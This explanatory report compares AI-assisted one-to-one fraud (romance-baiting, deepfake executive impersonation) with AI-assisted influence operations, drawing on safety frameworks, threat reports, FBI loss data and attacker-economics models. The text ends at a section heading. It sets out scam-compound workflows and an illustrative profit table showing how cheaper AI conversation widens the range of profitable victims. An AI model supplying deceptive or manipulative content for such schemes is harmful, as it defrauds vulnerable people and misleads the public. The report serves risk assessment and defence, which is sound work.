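# Targeted deception of individuals and population-scale persuasion as AI hazards

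## The two hazards and the terms needed to compare them

Targeted deception and mass persuasion are two kinds of harm that people can do with AI models. In targeted deception, someone makes a chosen person believe something false in order to get money, access or information from them. In romance-baiting, for example, a fraudster builds emotional trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Another example is executive impersonation, in which someone poses as a senior manager in a call or message to obtain a payment or access. Mass persuasion changes beliefs or behaviour across a large population, using true or false claims. Its usual malicious form is the influence operation, a coordinated and mostly covert campaign to change public opinion. AI developers and regulators tend to put both hazards in a single category, "harmful manipulation", so anyone who assesses a new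 model has to decide whether that category covers one danger or two.

In *How I Lost My Life Savings in 76 Days*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, a retired American sportswriter aged 82 describes losing $271,000 to romance-baiting. It began with a text about a barbecue, apparently sent to the wrong number. The sender claimed to be a 37-year-old woman with a jewellery business, sent photographs from the places she said she was visiting, and soon suggested that he trade in gold on a website that turned out to be a fake copy of a real one. On his first night he seemed to make $1,920. He withdrew his savings in stages, lied to his financial adviser about why, and took out a $20,000 loan. By early October the site showed a fictitious balance of $1.3 million, and the fraudsters wanted $216,000 in "taxes" before he could withdraw any of it. The woman's photographs were probably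 stolen or made with AI.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that tried to influence people's opinions. Working from Russia, the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel, and told the model to hide any linguistic sign of their origin. The institute's website offered a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and many scholarly articles. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were genuine research attributed to the wrong person, such as a paper on migration governance credited to a professor of food science. Most of the posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

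In both cases strangers hid who they were, but the cases have little else in common. One man lost all his savings and can state the amount to the nearest thousand dollars, while nobody knows whether the institute's posts improved any reader's opinion of Russia. These differences raise the question of whether one assessment can cover a model's usefulness for both jobs or whether each needs its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, classifies fraud under criminal uses of AI-generated content and political influence under manipulation, but its chapter on manipulation also includes criminals who persuade people to send money among the harms.

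### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most of the terms come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. It divides influence into coercion (threats and other irresistible incentives), exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. Persuasion can be rational persuasion or manipulation. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, so it is also a form of persuasion.

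They define a manipulative output as one that (1) is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer, (2) works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to degrade their decision-making. A rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents the person's capacity to reason.

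Manipulation without deception matters in fraud. Linderman (2026), in *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, describes a 43-year-old American who sent more than $90,000 to an online boyfriend over 237 days and 10,449 messages. She found his photographs on the Facebook page of a woman who had posted them as pictures of her own partner, met a second victim in person, and joined a support group for people like herself, but she kept paying. By the last payment she half knew that he did not exist. He had told her that her doubts were a failure of trust and that her friends were not on her side. El-Sayed and colleagues list gaslighting and alienation among manipulative strategies. They also distinguish manipulation that bypasses reason from manipulation that counters it by stirring emotions that the target is conscious of and that conflict with their own judgement. Her case looks like the second kind.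 The fraud needed a lie to start, but she kept paying after she had lost much of her belief in it, so a test that measured only whether people believe a model's false statements would miss part of what a fraudster can do.

Her case also fits poorly with another common definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and she had a good deal of awareness. According to the same report, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames a client about their body.

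Fraud always involves a falsehood, such as a fake trading site or a caller posing as the finance director, but mass persuasion need not. A political party could use a model to put accurate facts and sound arguments before millions of voters, which would count as rational persuasion under these definitions. Covert campaigns fall in between, because the lie may concern only who is speaking, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct in the posts themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments and images claiming that data centre construction was raising electricity prices for average families, a claim that people dispute in good faith. It also describes operators using invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

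### What "individual versus population" runs together

Targeted deception of individuals and population-scale persuasion differ in at least six ways. These differences do not always vary together, so the number of people affected is not enough to compare the two hazards.

| Dimension | Targeted deception | Mass persuasion | Cases that cross over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | One at a time, each handled separately | Thousands or millions at once | Fraud rings work hundreds of people in parallel; state operators hound single critics |
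| Falsehood | Necessary | Optional | True posts from invented people |
| Aim | An act, such as a payment | Usually a belief | Votes and petitions are acts |
| Length of contact | Often weeks or months | Often one post or a short exchange | Phone frauds that run their course in a day |
| Who gains | Criminals, in money | A state, party or cause, in political advantage | State operators who deceive officials to obtain information |
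| How harm adds up | Loss by loss | Through the total effect on a public | Widespread deceit also wears down general trust |

The number of targets does not reliably distinguish the two hazards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to target young men in Indonesia. Messages from the operators suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. The operators still deceived the men individually, keeping a file on each with an estimate of how much they could extract from him at the end. In the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described influence work involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Part of that effort went into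 intimidating individual dissidents, in some cases by impersonating US officials.

The length of contact varies just as widely within fraud. The second victim in Linderman's article later took a call from a man who said there was a warrant for her arrest. He kept her on the line while she drove to a shop and picked up $700 in gift cards, and a cashier told her to hang up. Most experimental evidence on AI persuasion comes from brief contact. The studies tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from a static text to a 30-minute session. This is close to how people encounter political messages, but much shorter than 237 days of courtship.

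The last row of the table matters most for assessment. The total harm from fraud is the sum of individual losses. According to Federal Trade Commission data that Linderman cites, more than 49,000 Americans reported losing a total of $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, an average of roughly $26,500 each. (Totals vary by source; AARP quotes an FBI figure of almost $561 million for 2024.) If a fraudster fails with 99 people and succeeds with one, the failures don't reduce that victim's loss, but an average effect across all 100 would hide it.

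In mass persuasion, the average effect on individuals is often what matters, but the harm need not be proportional to it. Suppose a campaign persuades 1% of a million voters to switch from one of two candidates to the other. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 20,000 votes. That is enough to overturn a 10,000-vote lead but not a 100,000-vote lead. Even if the result changes, no individual voter need have suffered a measurable loss. Akbulut and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they warn that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society.

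### Process and outcome, propensity and efficacy

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how persuasion works, from outcome harm, which comes from what it leads to. They argue that manipulation always carries process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, even if nothing bad follows. Rational persuasion carries no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. In one of their examples, a person is persuaded with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

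They chose to concentrate on process because outcomes depend heavily on context (advice to count calories helps one person and injures another who is already underweight). People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than that any particular result is, and a developer can act on a model's behaviour more directly than on its distant effects. These reasons are sensible and suit fraud well, but they suit truthful mass persuasion badly, since a campaign built on accurate facts has no process harm to detect, however much it shifts opinion and whoever is paying for it.

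Even within Google DeepMind, the meaning of "harmful manipulation" varies. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's public summary of the research by Akbulut and colleagues, describes it as tricking people into making harmful choices, which makes the outcome part of the definition. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt as harmful whether or not it succeeds. They note that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

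Akbulut and colleagues measure the two kinds of harm with two quantities. Propensity, their stand-in for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. They compute it as the share of responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They measure it twice, once with the model explicitly told to use such cues and once with the model given only a hidden goal to pursue.

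Efficacy, the stand-in for outcome harm, is how far people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model. Akbulut and colleagues express it as an odds ratio against a comparison group that read static information cards instead:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

p₁ is the share of people who, say, sign a petition after talking to the model, and p₀ is the share who sign after reading the cards. If p₁ is 40% and p₀ is 25%, the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had the same effect as the cards. The researchers call this measure *persuasive* efficacy, because good arguments in the conversation may change people's minds as much as manipulative ones do.

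In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. In population-scale persuasion, a model that argues only from accurate evidence could score zero on propensity and still sway many voters. In fraud, an assessor learns little from how often a model manipulates unprompted, because the fraudster will ask for manipulation outright. The assessor needs to know whether the model complies and whether the target pays.

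### Safety frameworks and who applies them

Developers use these measurements in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a typical example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. For the main risks, Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, a test result that triggers closer assessment.

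Google derives these levels from threat models. A threat model is an explicit account of who would cause harm, by what steps, against whom, and which of the steps AI makes easier. Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines the critical level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. For misuse, it counts only the harm added relative to a world without generative AI. This is a form of uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and without it. Google then designs tests around the same scenarios, so the tests miss any threat left out at the start. For example, if the only scenario is a chatbot that shifts political opinions, the tests will measure shifts in opinion, and a reassuring score will provide no evidence about the risk of romance-baiting.

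Developers make most of these assessments themselves, bringing in outside experts where they see a need, and release depends on the result. Google releases a model that has reached a critical level to outside users only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce it, and to documenting why the risks of any model it releases are acceptable. The framework also serves legal purposes under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its entry for harmful manipulation mentions influence operations and election interference but not fraud.

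How harm adds up also matters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes losses of $1 billion from a single incident. Reported romance-scam losses in the United States passed $1 billion in 2025, but they were spread across tens of thousands of separate cases. A loss of $271,000 is less than a three-thousandth of $1 billion.

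## Writing a threat model for one-to-one fraud

The claim "criminals could use this model for scams" is too vague to test. To make it testable, an assessor has to split the fraud into stages, find the one that requires the most resources from the attacker, and ask what AI changes there. The answers differ so much between romance-baiting and executive impersonation that each needs its own threat model.

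### Romance-baiting

The attacker in romance-baiting is often an organised business. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 145 insiders, focusing on the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper identifies more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. The companies inside them have personnel departments, training courses and quotas that managers enforce with threats and violence. An attacker like this already has staff, scripts and capital, so testing whether a lone amateur could run a romance scam with a chatbot would not measure how much AI helps such a business.

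Gressel and colleagues call the stages of the fraud Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send opening messages in bulk, such as texts to a "wrong number". In the first few conversations they learn the target's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and the team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts. In the Line, a worker poses as someone attractive and self-made, builds trust over weeks or months, and gradually introduces the subject of investing. Once the victim trusts this person, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior operator for the Sinker. The senior operator brings the victim onto a fake trading platform, allows some small withdrawals, presses for larger deposits and invents fees when the victim tries to take the money out. The retired sportswriter who lost his savings went through all three stages.

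Most of the work is conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, and the rest handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The technology is cheap. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a trading site cost a little over $200. The conversations are scripted, repetitive and almost entirely in text, so they are the obvious part to automate with a language model.

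Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% figure in their summary to scam labour in general, but it comes from a single division. It is a share of headcount, not cost. A captive worker may cost the company far less than a senior specialist, in which case conversation accounts for much less than 87% of spending. The figure also combines the Hook, which takes a few messages per person, with the Line, in which someone must keep up a consistent character for weeks.

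From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from a victim's pasted messages. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described pilot projects, such as having one worker keep up several chats at once with generated replies. None reported a model running the whole Line or the whole fraud. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. Senior specialists still handled the Sinker, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

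The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so "34 out of 34" is good evidence that the practice was widespread but not that every compound had adopted it. The cost comparison will also go out of date quickly, because it depends on the price of model access and the cost of holding people captive, which rises when police raid compounds. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually. They argue that syndicates will copy any competitor that increases its margins by automating, that raids will make large workforces harder to keep, and that model access will get cheaper. These arguments are reasonable, but the one about margins depends on automation being profitable, and the insiders said that it was not yet.

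An assessor should write down two scenarios. In the first, a worker uses the model as an assistant to hold more conversations and work in more languages. In the second, the model replaces the worker and has to sustain a relationship on its own. Testing only the second scenario could produce a reassuring result even if scam compounds already use the model every day as an assistant.

### Executive impersonation

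In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. According to the police account in the South China Morning Post, he then joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other company representatives. They were deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reports. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

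Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, and quotes Arup's statement that none of its internal systems were compromised. The money was already gone when the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The course of events suggests four stages:

1. The fraudsters choose a company and find out who can make payments and whose instructions that person would follow.
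2. They make the false identity convincing.
3. They give the order, with a reason not to discuss it or to hurry.
4. They move the money out of reach before the bank can recall it.

The employee already accepted his boss's authority, so the fraudsters did not need to spend weeks earning his trust, and this fraud has nothing like the Line. They only had to pose as someone with that authority until the transfers were made. Their demand for secrecy discouraged him from asking the colleagues who could have exposed them.

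The hard stage was probably faking the identity. The written message had not been enough, but the deepfakes defeated the sort of check that a careful employee might ask for, a video call with familiar faces. AI therefore helped most by generating video and voices. A text-only chatbot could have improved little except the message that he doubted, though it might still help in the first stage by collecting names, reporting lines and details of current projects from public sources. An assessor would have to test that separately, because a score for emotional rapport would not measure it.

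One spectacular case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The Hong Kong police said that they had not encountered a bogus video conference in such a scheme before. But it is enough to show that "targeted deception" contains at least two threat models:

| | Romance-baiting | Executive impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the victim complies | Affection and trust in a new acquaintance | Obedience to a known superior |
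| Contact before the first payment | Weeks or months | A message and a call |
| Main constraint on the attacker | Hours of conversation | A convincing identity |
| Where AI helps most | Text, translation, memory of earlier chats | Voice, video, research on the company |
| What a test should measure | Trust and compliance over a long exchange; conversations per worker | Whether staff who know the real person accept the fake; time saved on preparation |

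### When an attempt pays

Finding the costly stage is useful only if the assessor can work out what happens when it gets cheaper. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied this question for internet crime long before criminals had chatbots. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, such as spam, from non-scalable or targeted ones, which take some effort for every person attacked. In both cases the attacker's revenue is

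revenue = N × Y × V

where N is the number of people attacked, Y the share who fall for it and V the average amount taken from each victim. Doubling N doubles the revenue of either kind of attack. It also doubles the cost of a targeted attack, but it hardly changes the cost of a scalable one.

Targeted attackers could reach far fewer people than spammers. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker with the same budget who spent one hour of minimum-wage labour on each target would have reached 386 people. Better persuasion could not make up for a disadvantage in reach of roughly 900,000 to one. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of recipients fell for personalised phishing emails and 16% for generic ones, a 4.5-fold improvement. Targeted attackers therefore had to look for the few people from whom they could take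 far more than average. Spammers could hardly afford to personalise at all. With the same 4.5-fold improvement, personalising would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, turns to the individual decision to pursue a target. If p is the chance that the target eventually pays, V the payment and C the cost of the attempt, an attempt is profitable on average when

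p × V > C

Herley writes the same condition in terms of net gain, G = V − C, as p > C / (G + C). If one target in a hundred pays, the net gain from that target must exceed 99 times the cost of an attempt, because it has to cover the 99 failures.

This explains the puzzle in Herley's title. The opening email of a "Nigerian prince" fraud costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a laborious correspondence. The people who waste the most of the scammer's time are those who write back for weeks before realising it is a fraud. An absurd story puts them off at the start. Herley argues that a more believable email would attract more replies and eventually more victims, but would make less money. Romance-baiting companies achieve the same result by questioning people early and dropping the doubtful ones.

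Fraudsters have less reason to be so selective when conversation is cheap. The figures below are invented and assume that several weeks of conversation with one target cost $200 with a human worker and $20 with an equally convincing model.

| Target (illustrative) | Chance of paying | Payment | Expected revenue | Profit at $200 | Profit at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and trusting | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $980 |
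| Poorer and trusting | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | −$100 | $80 |
| Wealthy and wary | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100 | −$100 | $80 |
| Poorer and wary | 0.2% | $5,000 | $10 | −$190 | −$10 |

With human workers, only people who are both wealthy and trusting are worth pursuing. At $20 per target, it also becomes profitable to pursue people with a tenth of the money, or wealthy people who are a tenth as likely to pay. The model in this example is no more persuasive than the worker it replaces, so all the new victims come from the lower cost. A test that only compared the model's persuasiveness with a human's would show no uplift.

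The table leaves out the later stages, which limit the effect. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that getting into an account is often much easier than getting money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal passwords need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. The supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. Suppose 5% of the poorer, trusting targets in the example reach the Sinker, and each of them costs $1,000 in specialists' time and laundering. That adds $50 to the average cost per target, whoever does the talking. Using the model then lowers the total from $250 to $70, leaving a profit of $30 per person. If 10% reached the Sinker, the total would be $120 even with the model, and the group would no longer be profitable.

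Real attackers also rank their targets, as the compounds do. In Herley's model, the attacker works down the list until the next group contains more than G/C non-payers for every payer, where G is the net gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. In one example, 1% of the population would pay, G is nine times C, and the ranking places a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. The attacker then profits most by approaching 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of the potential payers. If the cost of an attempt falls by 90% and nothing else changes, Herley's formula gives about 19% of the population and 82% of the payers. The number of victims rises about 2.4 times, while the number of people approached rises more than elevenfold. The growth in scam messages would therefore be a large overestimate of the growth in losses.

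How much of this applies today depends on whom the attacker would otherwise employ. A compound with captive workers already spends little on conversations, so replacing the workers with AI may save it little or nothing. A small group that would have to pay its staff would save more, provided it can find someone to launder the money. AI could also raise p, and Gressel and colleagues found some evidence of that in a seven-day trust experiment.

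Executive impersonation follows the same inequality with very different numbers. With $25.6 million at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would justify spending up to $25,600 on each attempt. The price of a few messages makes no difference at that level, but cheaper and more convincing deepfakes could raise the chance of success against large firms and make smaller firms worth attacking.

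### What the loss figures show about AI

The latest official US figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for about 85% of the 2025 total.

The FBI's fraud categories do not match the threat models. "Confidence/romance" fraud accounts for $929 million, but the FBI assigns each complaint to one crime type, and many victims of romance-baiting probably appear under investment fraud, which accounts for $8.6 billion. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of that to cryptocurrency investment scams, about $117,000 per complaint. The scams it describes closely resemble romance-baiting, with contact by text or dating app, fake profits, and then invented taxes and fees, but the category also includes people who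 joined fake investment groups without any courtship.

The nearest category to executive impersonation is "business email compromise", with $3 billion in losses from 24,768 complaints. It covers criminals who break into email accounts as well as those who only pretend to be someone. A single loss the size of Arup's would equal the losses from about 208 average complaints. Money is also an incomplete measure of harm. The FBI describes applicants who use voice spoofing in online job interviews, generally to get into a company's network, and notes that the direct losses are small.

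The FBI also labels complaints as AI-related:

| Crime type | Reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence/romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The last column relies on a label that the FBI applies to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, so it does not measure the share of losses that AI causes. The label misses victims who never realised that a machine had written or translated the messages, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. It can also overcount, since a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme would seem to qualify even if the fraudsters used no AI.

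If the 34 insider accounts are typical, some AI tool plays a part in most of the romance-baiting that comes out of compounds, although only 2% of reported romance losses are labelled as involving AI. But using AI doesn't necessarily mean gaining uplift from it. The companies made a great deal of money before they had language models, and a worker who now translates with ChatGPT might have managed with an older translation program. Estimating uplift would require something like the takings per worker before and after a company adopted the tools, or a comparison between similar companies with and without them.

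Nobody can simply attribute the latest 26% rise in total losses to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Since then they have grown by between 21% and 33% a year. This slower growth does not prove that AI has had little effect, because many other things changed over the same period, including the use of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report.

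Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can examine the accounts they ban for misuse, so their reports can establish that a group used a model and at which stage of the fraud. They cannot show what share of fraud losses involved a model, because a developer sees requests to its own model but seldom the victim's bank transfer. It also cannot see the group's use of a competitor's model or one the group runs on its own computers. Detection is also uneven, because a request for a warm reply to a lonely person looks harmless on its own. The moderation filters that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to recognise romance-baiting.

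The fake dating agency that OpenAI found targeting young Indonesians is useful evidence within those limits. A chatbot handled part of the conversation, and the operators' unverified figures suggest that they took a small sum from each man. One would expect this pattern if cheap conversation made poorer targets worthwhile, but a compound full of unpaid workers could produce it without any AI.

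## Writing a threat model for mass persuasion

A campaign aimed at a population usually has a state, a party or a hired firm behind it. Its organizers have to produce messages, get voters to see them, change some voters' minds, and hope the change lasts until those voters act on it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and real campaigns spend heavily to get their attention. Most research on AI persuasion, they argue, tests only acceptance, because participants in an experiment have to look at whatever the researchers show them.

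The number of votes a campaign gains is roughly

votes gained = (N × r × s × d) − u

N is the size of the electorate, r is the share of it that the campaign reaches, and s is the average shift in support among those reached. The variable d is the share of that shift that lasts until people vote, and u is the number of votes that opponents win back with their own messages.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a campaign reaches 2% of an electorate of 10 million, or 200,000 people. Support for its candidate rises by 3 percentage points among them, adding 6,000 supporters. One third of that shift lasts until election day, so the campaign gains about 2,000 votes, ignoring any response from opponents.

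If all 2,000 people switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin moves by 4,000 votes. With seven million votes cast, that overturns a lead of less than 0.06 percentage points, and national results are seldom so close. But if the same 2,000 people all live in one district where 50,000 vote, the margin there moves by 8 percentage points. A threat model therefore has to specify which contest the attacker wants to change and how the attacker would find the voters who can change it.

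| Change to the example (illustrative) | People reached | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 3 points | One third | 2,000 |
| Ten times as many posts, same readers and shift | 200,000 | 3 points | One third | 2,000 |
| Messages twice as persuasive | 200,000 | 6 points | One third | 4,000 |
| Shift never fades | 200,000 | 3 points | All | 6,000 |
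| Ten times the audience | 2,000,000 | 3 points | One third | 20,000 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but some factors can grow much more than others. The lasting share can at most triple. To have the same effect as a tenfold larger audience, the messages would have to shift support by 30 points. Reach could in principle grow fiftyfold, so it matters most in this example, and an assessor should first ask whether AI helps an attacker find a larger audience.

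AI most clearly helps a propagandist by producing text and images at low cost, but the volume of output is not a term in the formula. Ten times as many posts gain nothing unless more people see them or the same people find them more convincing. Low-cost conversation can change whom a fraudster finds worth pursuing, but propagandists often spent little on writing compared with what they spent on getting noticed.

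### What campaigns achieve in real elections

A 3-point shift is large compared with what real campaigns achieve. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments in the United States with nine of their own, run with a door-to-door canvassing organisation. When campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and they thought the evidence could support at most one in 175. Among the 200,000 people in the example, that would be 250 votes at the first rate and about 1,100 at the second.

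Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the result is that, close to election day, most voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most choose by party label. Campaigns had measurable effects in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. They also seemed to work many months before a general election. Excluding one unusual study, early contact moved voters by about 3 points when measured immediately. Only two of those studies measured again later, and in both the effect had faded. An assessor who used the early figure without accounting for d would badly overestimate the threat.

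The experiments' results cannot be explained by each side's advertising cancelling the other's. The researchers randomly assigned individual voters to receive a campaign's message or not, and the opposing campaign did not know who was in which group, so its own messages would have moved both groups alike and left the difference between them intact. A shift measured during a live campaign already reflects an audience that hears from both sides, so u in the formula should cover only the extra replies that the new campaign provokes. A shift measured in a laboratory, with no opponent present, needs a much larger deduction.

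All the experiments took place in the United States before large language models were in wide use, and few of them tested online or television advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a later experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Averages can also hide voters who are easier to persuade. The canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which groups responded, and then concentrated on them. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polling, experience and intuition. The method was expensive and worked only in some elections. An AI system that made such experiments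 cheap could raise s even if its arguments were no better.

### Generated posts

The simplest way to deliver a message is to generate posts and publish them from accounts the campaign controls. OpenAI's threat reports describe several operations that did this and rate each one on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category 1 is activity on one platform that does not spread, Category 3 covers several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means mainstream media have picked up the material. The last row comes from OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

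| Operation | Likely origin | What OpenAI observed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles about African politics | Russia | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
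| Posts for the Rybar network | Russia | 1.4 million subscribers on the main Telegram channel; no sign of mainstream coverage | High 3 |
| Promotion of the International Burke Institute | Russia | Few views for most posts; larger Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Criticism of US tariffs and technology policy | China | Little or no engagement | 1 |

The categories can't substitute for r. The Argentine operation, whose posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, ranks above a network with 1.4 million subscribers because the scale gives weight to news coverage. The African operation got its coverage by publishing many articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. In both cases, editors at real news sites gave the operators an audience they did not have.

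One episode from the Rybar network comes close to a natural experiment. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and without human-written tweets for comparison, nobody can tell whether AI helped or hurt. But the same model wrote all six, so the model's writing ability can hardly explain why one got more than 2,600 times as many views as another.

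An operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, had even less success. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan it, but the operation apparently went ahead without the model. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. These removals probably limited its reach.

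As with fraud, detection is uneven, and a campaign that passed for ordinary political talk might be more effective than the detected ones and missing from the record. The reports also measure views, followers and news coverage, which help estimate r but not s or d. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators were fitting AI into their existing ways of working.

Researchers who study misinformation had reasons to expect small audiences. Simon and Altay argue that the main bottleneck is attention. People have limited time, most of them rely on a few sources they trust, and false stories were plentiful before AI. In their view, demand matters more than supply because people who consume misinformation tend to seek it out. Better production values would not help much either, since a poor video shared by the BBC persuades more people than a polished one from a stranger,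 and AI can hardly supply the BBC's reputation.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on who sees such content. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed group that ran fake American accounts, reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian influence accounts, and exposure was much higher among Republicans. Multiplying total reach by an average shift is misleading here because many of the people reached already agreed with the message. A better estimate would calculate r and s separately for each group of voters and add up the results.

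The same review warns against ignoring the small groups that see a lot of false or extreme content, where it considers the risk of real-world harm greatest. It also notes that evidence from outside the United States and Western Europe is scarce and that the harms there may be more severe. Simon and Altay limit their argument to democracies and concede that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. The African operation in OpenAI's report targeted countries that this research has barely covered.

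### Networks of fake personas

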